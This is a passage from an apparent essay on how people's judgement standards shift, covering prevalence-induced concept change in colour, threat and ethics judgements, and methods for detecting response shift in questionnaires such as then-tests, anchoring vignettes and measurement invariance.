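An observer's standard can also change within an hour. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, dots from the blue half of the range made up 50 per cent of the series throughout. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6 per cent. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements stayed the same.

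The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they made the change suddenly. In a study of 91 students, it also appeared among those asked to be consistent and among those who could win $10 for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

Two further studies tested social judgements instead of colours. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students judged more of the neutral ones to be threats. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. Some proposals were harmless, such as asking people to list cities they would like to visit, and others were borderline, such as telling people that a plant relieves itching when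 it actually causes itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the borderline ones.

This can hide an improvement, as a hypothetical committee shows. In its first year, the committee receives 30 clearly unethical proposals and 40 borderline ones, and rejects all 30 of the unethical proposals and 10 of the borderline ones. Some years later, it receives 5 clearly unethical proposals and 40 borderline ones, and rejects all 5 and 20 of the borderline ones. Its rejections have fallen from 40 to 25, but by its original standard they would have fallen to 15. Members who judge their progress by the number of rejections will see a drop of 15, when the drop by the original standard was 25.

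One explanation is that people judge each case partly by its rank among the cases they have seen recently. At first, about half of all dots are bluer than a dot from the middle of the range, but later only about 6 per cent are, so the same dot ranks among the bluest. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that the effect shrinks or vanishes if researchers also add more extreme examples of the rare category, so that a borderline case keeps its rank. They also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. It made the opposite error, putting borderline cases in the common category, so learning from a changing sequence does not by itself produce the effect.

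Feedback also affects how people judge. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots online. When people received no feedback, they widened the category "blue", as in the original study. When the researchers told them after each dot whether they had been correct, they narrowed it. Without feedback, people may start to say yes more often because they notice that they keep answering no, whereas with feedback they notice that they are calling too many purple dots blue. Lyu and colleagues defined the correct answers by splitting the range of colours in the middle, but giving similar feedback about whether a proposal is unethical would require first settling a moral question.

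Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results.

- *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract from 2025, reports two successful replications with colours.
- A researcher who commented on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* in March 2026 had reproduced the first study's results from its original data, but a student under the researcher's supervision had failed to replicate the study with new participants online.
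- An experiment with 419 young women found that they called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking didn't find this with 201 women, but thought that the design was partly to blame, because it rarely showed the borderline bodies whose classification was most likely to change.
- McDonagh and Sweeny (2025), in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes*, varied the share of angry faces between 25 and 75 per cent. People's tendency to see anger in unclear expressions was just as strong either way. The experiment differed from Levari's in several respects, so it limits the effect more than it contradicts it.

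The effect seems well established for colours in the laboratory, though perhaps less so online. How often it affects moral judgements outside the laboratory, where cases arrive over years and people can argue about them, is less certain. Still, it gives reformers a reason to keep old cases on file. An ethics committee can check whether its standards have moved by slipping a few proposals from its first year in among the new ones.

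### When the scale itself may have moved

Questionnaires have the same problem, since people who rate themselves on a scale have to decide what the numbers mean. In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change that can occur between two rounds of a questionnaire. In *alpha change*, what is being measured changes and the person uses the scale as before. In *beta change*, the person recalibrates the scale, so the same number stands for a different amount. In *gamma change*, the person understands the question differently, so the two answers are no longer about the same thing.

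Suppose Marta rates her own generosity from 1 to 7 at age 20 and again at 40. At 20, she spends 24 hours a month helping strangers and gives herself one point for every four hours, so she answers 6. At 40, she answers 3. The table shows three ways her rating could have dropped, and a fourth case in which she really changes but her rating stays the same.

| | Hours a month | What earns a point | Rating |
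|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 | 24 | 4 hours | 6 |
| At 40, alpha change | 12 | 4 hours | 3 |
| At 40, beta change | 24 | 8 hours | 3 |
| At 40, gamma change | 24 | Patience with her family | 3 |
| At 40, alpha and beta change together | 12 | 2 hours | 6 |

In the beta case, she may have met people who do far more than she does. In the gamma case, she now thinks generosity is mainly about how people treat those they live with, and she knows she is short-tempered. A researcher with only the ratings could not tell these three cases apart and would miss the change in the last one.

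Medical researchers call such shifts in meaning *response shift*. They became interested in it partly because people with serious illnesses often rate their quality of life surprisingly high. In a widely used 1999 account, Sprangers and Schwartz divided response shift into changes in a person's internal standards, values, and idea of what quality of life is.

Suppose a keen runner rates his mobility at 8 out of 10 and his relationships at 6, and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. His quality of life is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. After an illness his mobility drops to 3, but he becomes closer to his family, and his relationships rise to 9. With his old weights, his quality of life is now 4.8. If the two weights have swapped, it is 7.2, almost what it was before.

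A doctor who wants to know what the illness did to the patient may treat his new weights as interference to remove from the data, but for someone studying value change they are the finding. It would be odd to tell the patient that his quality of life is really 4.8, since that figure depends on priorities he no longer has. It would be equally odd to report that the illness made hardly any difference. Each figure is correct for its own weights, and a record of how far he can walk provides information that neither figure does.

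Researchers have several ways to check whether a scale kept its meaning. In the simplest, the *then-test*, people rate their earlier selves again afterwards. George Howard and colleagues (1979) described a workshop for the US Air Force that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, they explained that they had learned what dogmatism was and now thought they had been much more dogmatic at the start. In Marta's beta case, she would give her younger self a 3 on her present scale, and the apparent decline would vanish. The method's weakness is that it relies on memory. If bad memories fade faster than good ones, as Mastroianni and Gilbert suppose, people may also remember their younger selves too kindly.

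Researchers can avoid this with *anchoring vignettes*, in which people rate the same fictional person on each occasion. If the fictional Ana helps strangers for 16 hours a month, Marta at 20 would give her a 4. At 40, Marta would give Ana a 4 again in the alpha case, but a 2 in the beta case. Gary King and colleagues (2004) used the method to compare China and Mexico. People in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico reported, which was surprising because Mexican voters had recently removed a ruling party and Chinese voters could not. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the same fictional citizens, the order of the two countries reversed.

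A third method, testing for *measurement invariance*, needs no extra questions about Ana or the past, but does need several questions about the same attitude and answers from many people. Researchers assume that each answer depends on the underlying attitude in roughly this way:

answer = *τ* + *λη*

Here *η* is the strength of the attitude, *λ* is how strongly the answer to a question depends on it, and *τ* is the answer that someone with an *η* of zero would give. Each question has its own *τ* and *λ*. Researchers first check whether the same questions still group together, then whether each *λ* has stayed the same, and then whether each *τ* has. Roughly, a failure at the first stage suggests gamma change, and a failure at the last suggests beta change.

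Suppose three questions about generosity have *λ*s of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the average attitude falls by 2, the average answers should fall by 2, 1 and 1. If they fall by 2, 1 and 0 instead, people are probably using the third question differently. But suppose they do fall by 2, 1 and 1. The attitude may have weakened, or it may have stayed the same while people became stricter about all three questions in exactly those proportions. The equation for the second possibility is the same as for the first, because

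*τ* + *λ*(*η* − 2) = (*τ* − 2*λ*) + *λη*.

So the method can detect a scale that has moved unevenly, but not one that has moved as a whole. This is a small version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in human behaviour. More answers to the same questions would not solve it, and researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as a count of hours.

### How far the records depend on evaluation

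All of these researchers could show that the judge affects a judgement of change only because they had something to compare the judgement with. Tobia's participants read about the same two characters in opposite orders. Mastroianni and Gilbert compared beliefs about decline with descriptions that people had given at the time. Levari and colleagues knew the colour of every dot. The claim that people's scales move is itself a claim about change, so it needs evidence that did not move with them. Without such evidence, nobody could tell whether the judge or the world had drifted, and experiments like these could not count against the reality of either kind of drift.

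But somebody made each of these records, and some rely heavily on evaluation. The colour of a dot is a set of numbers that a computer uses to display it, whereas the "objective ethicality" of a proposal is an average of ratings. Levari and colleagues recruited 361 Americans online to rate proposals, excluded five of them, and classed a proposal as ethical if its average rating was above 6 out of 7 and as unethical if it was 4 or below. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. They make the same point about colour, since the numbers describe a dot exactly but don't define where blue begins.

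Even so, the ratings can be used to detect a change in the students' standards. The researchers collected the ratings before the students saw any proposals, so the ratings could not shift along with those standards. Raters from 1950 might have put the proposals in a very different order, but researchers could still have used that order to check whether students treated similar proposals differently at the end. The ratings show that the students became stricter, but not whether they were too lenient at the start or too strict at the end.

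Newman and colleagues' first study depended more directly on evaluation, because the researchers decided which changes were for the better. Lee and Feldman pointed out that nobody had checked whether participants agreed, and added a question to find out. In Newman and colleagues' second study, the researchers only had to establish which changes suited liberals and which suited conservatives, without deciding which were better.

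Evaluation influences a record most by affecting what goes into it. Earlier researchers had thought kindness to strangers was worth a question, so Mastroianni and Gilbert could examine whether people let strangers go ahead of them. If those researchers had cared most about chastity or respect for elders, their surveys might have recorded a large change over the same years. Both sets of answers could be accurate. Similarly, a record of Marta's hours would show the alpha change and rule out any fall in her help to strangers in the beta and gamma cases, but it would not show that she had come to mean something else by generosity. Somebody would discover that only if they thought it was worth asking her about.
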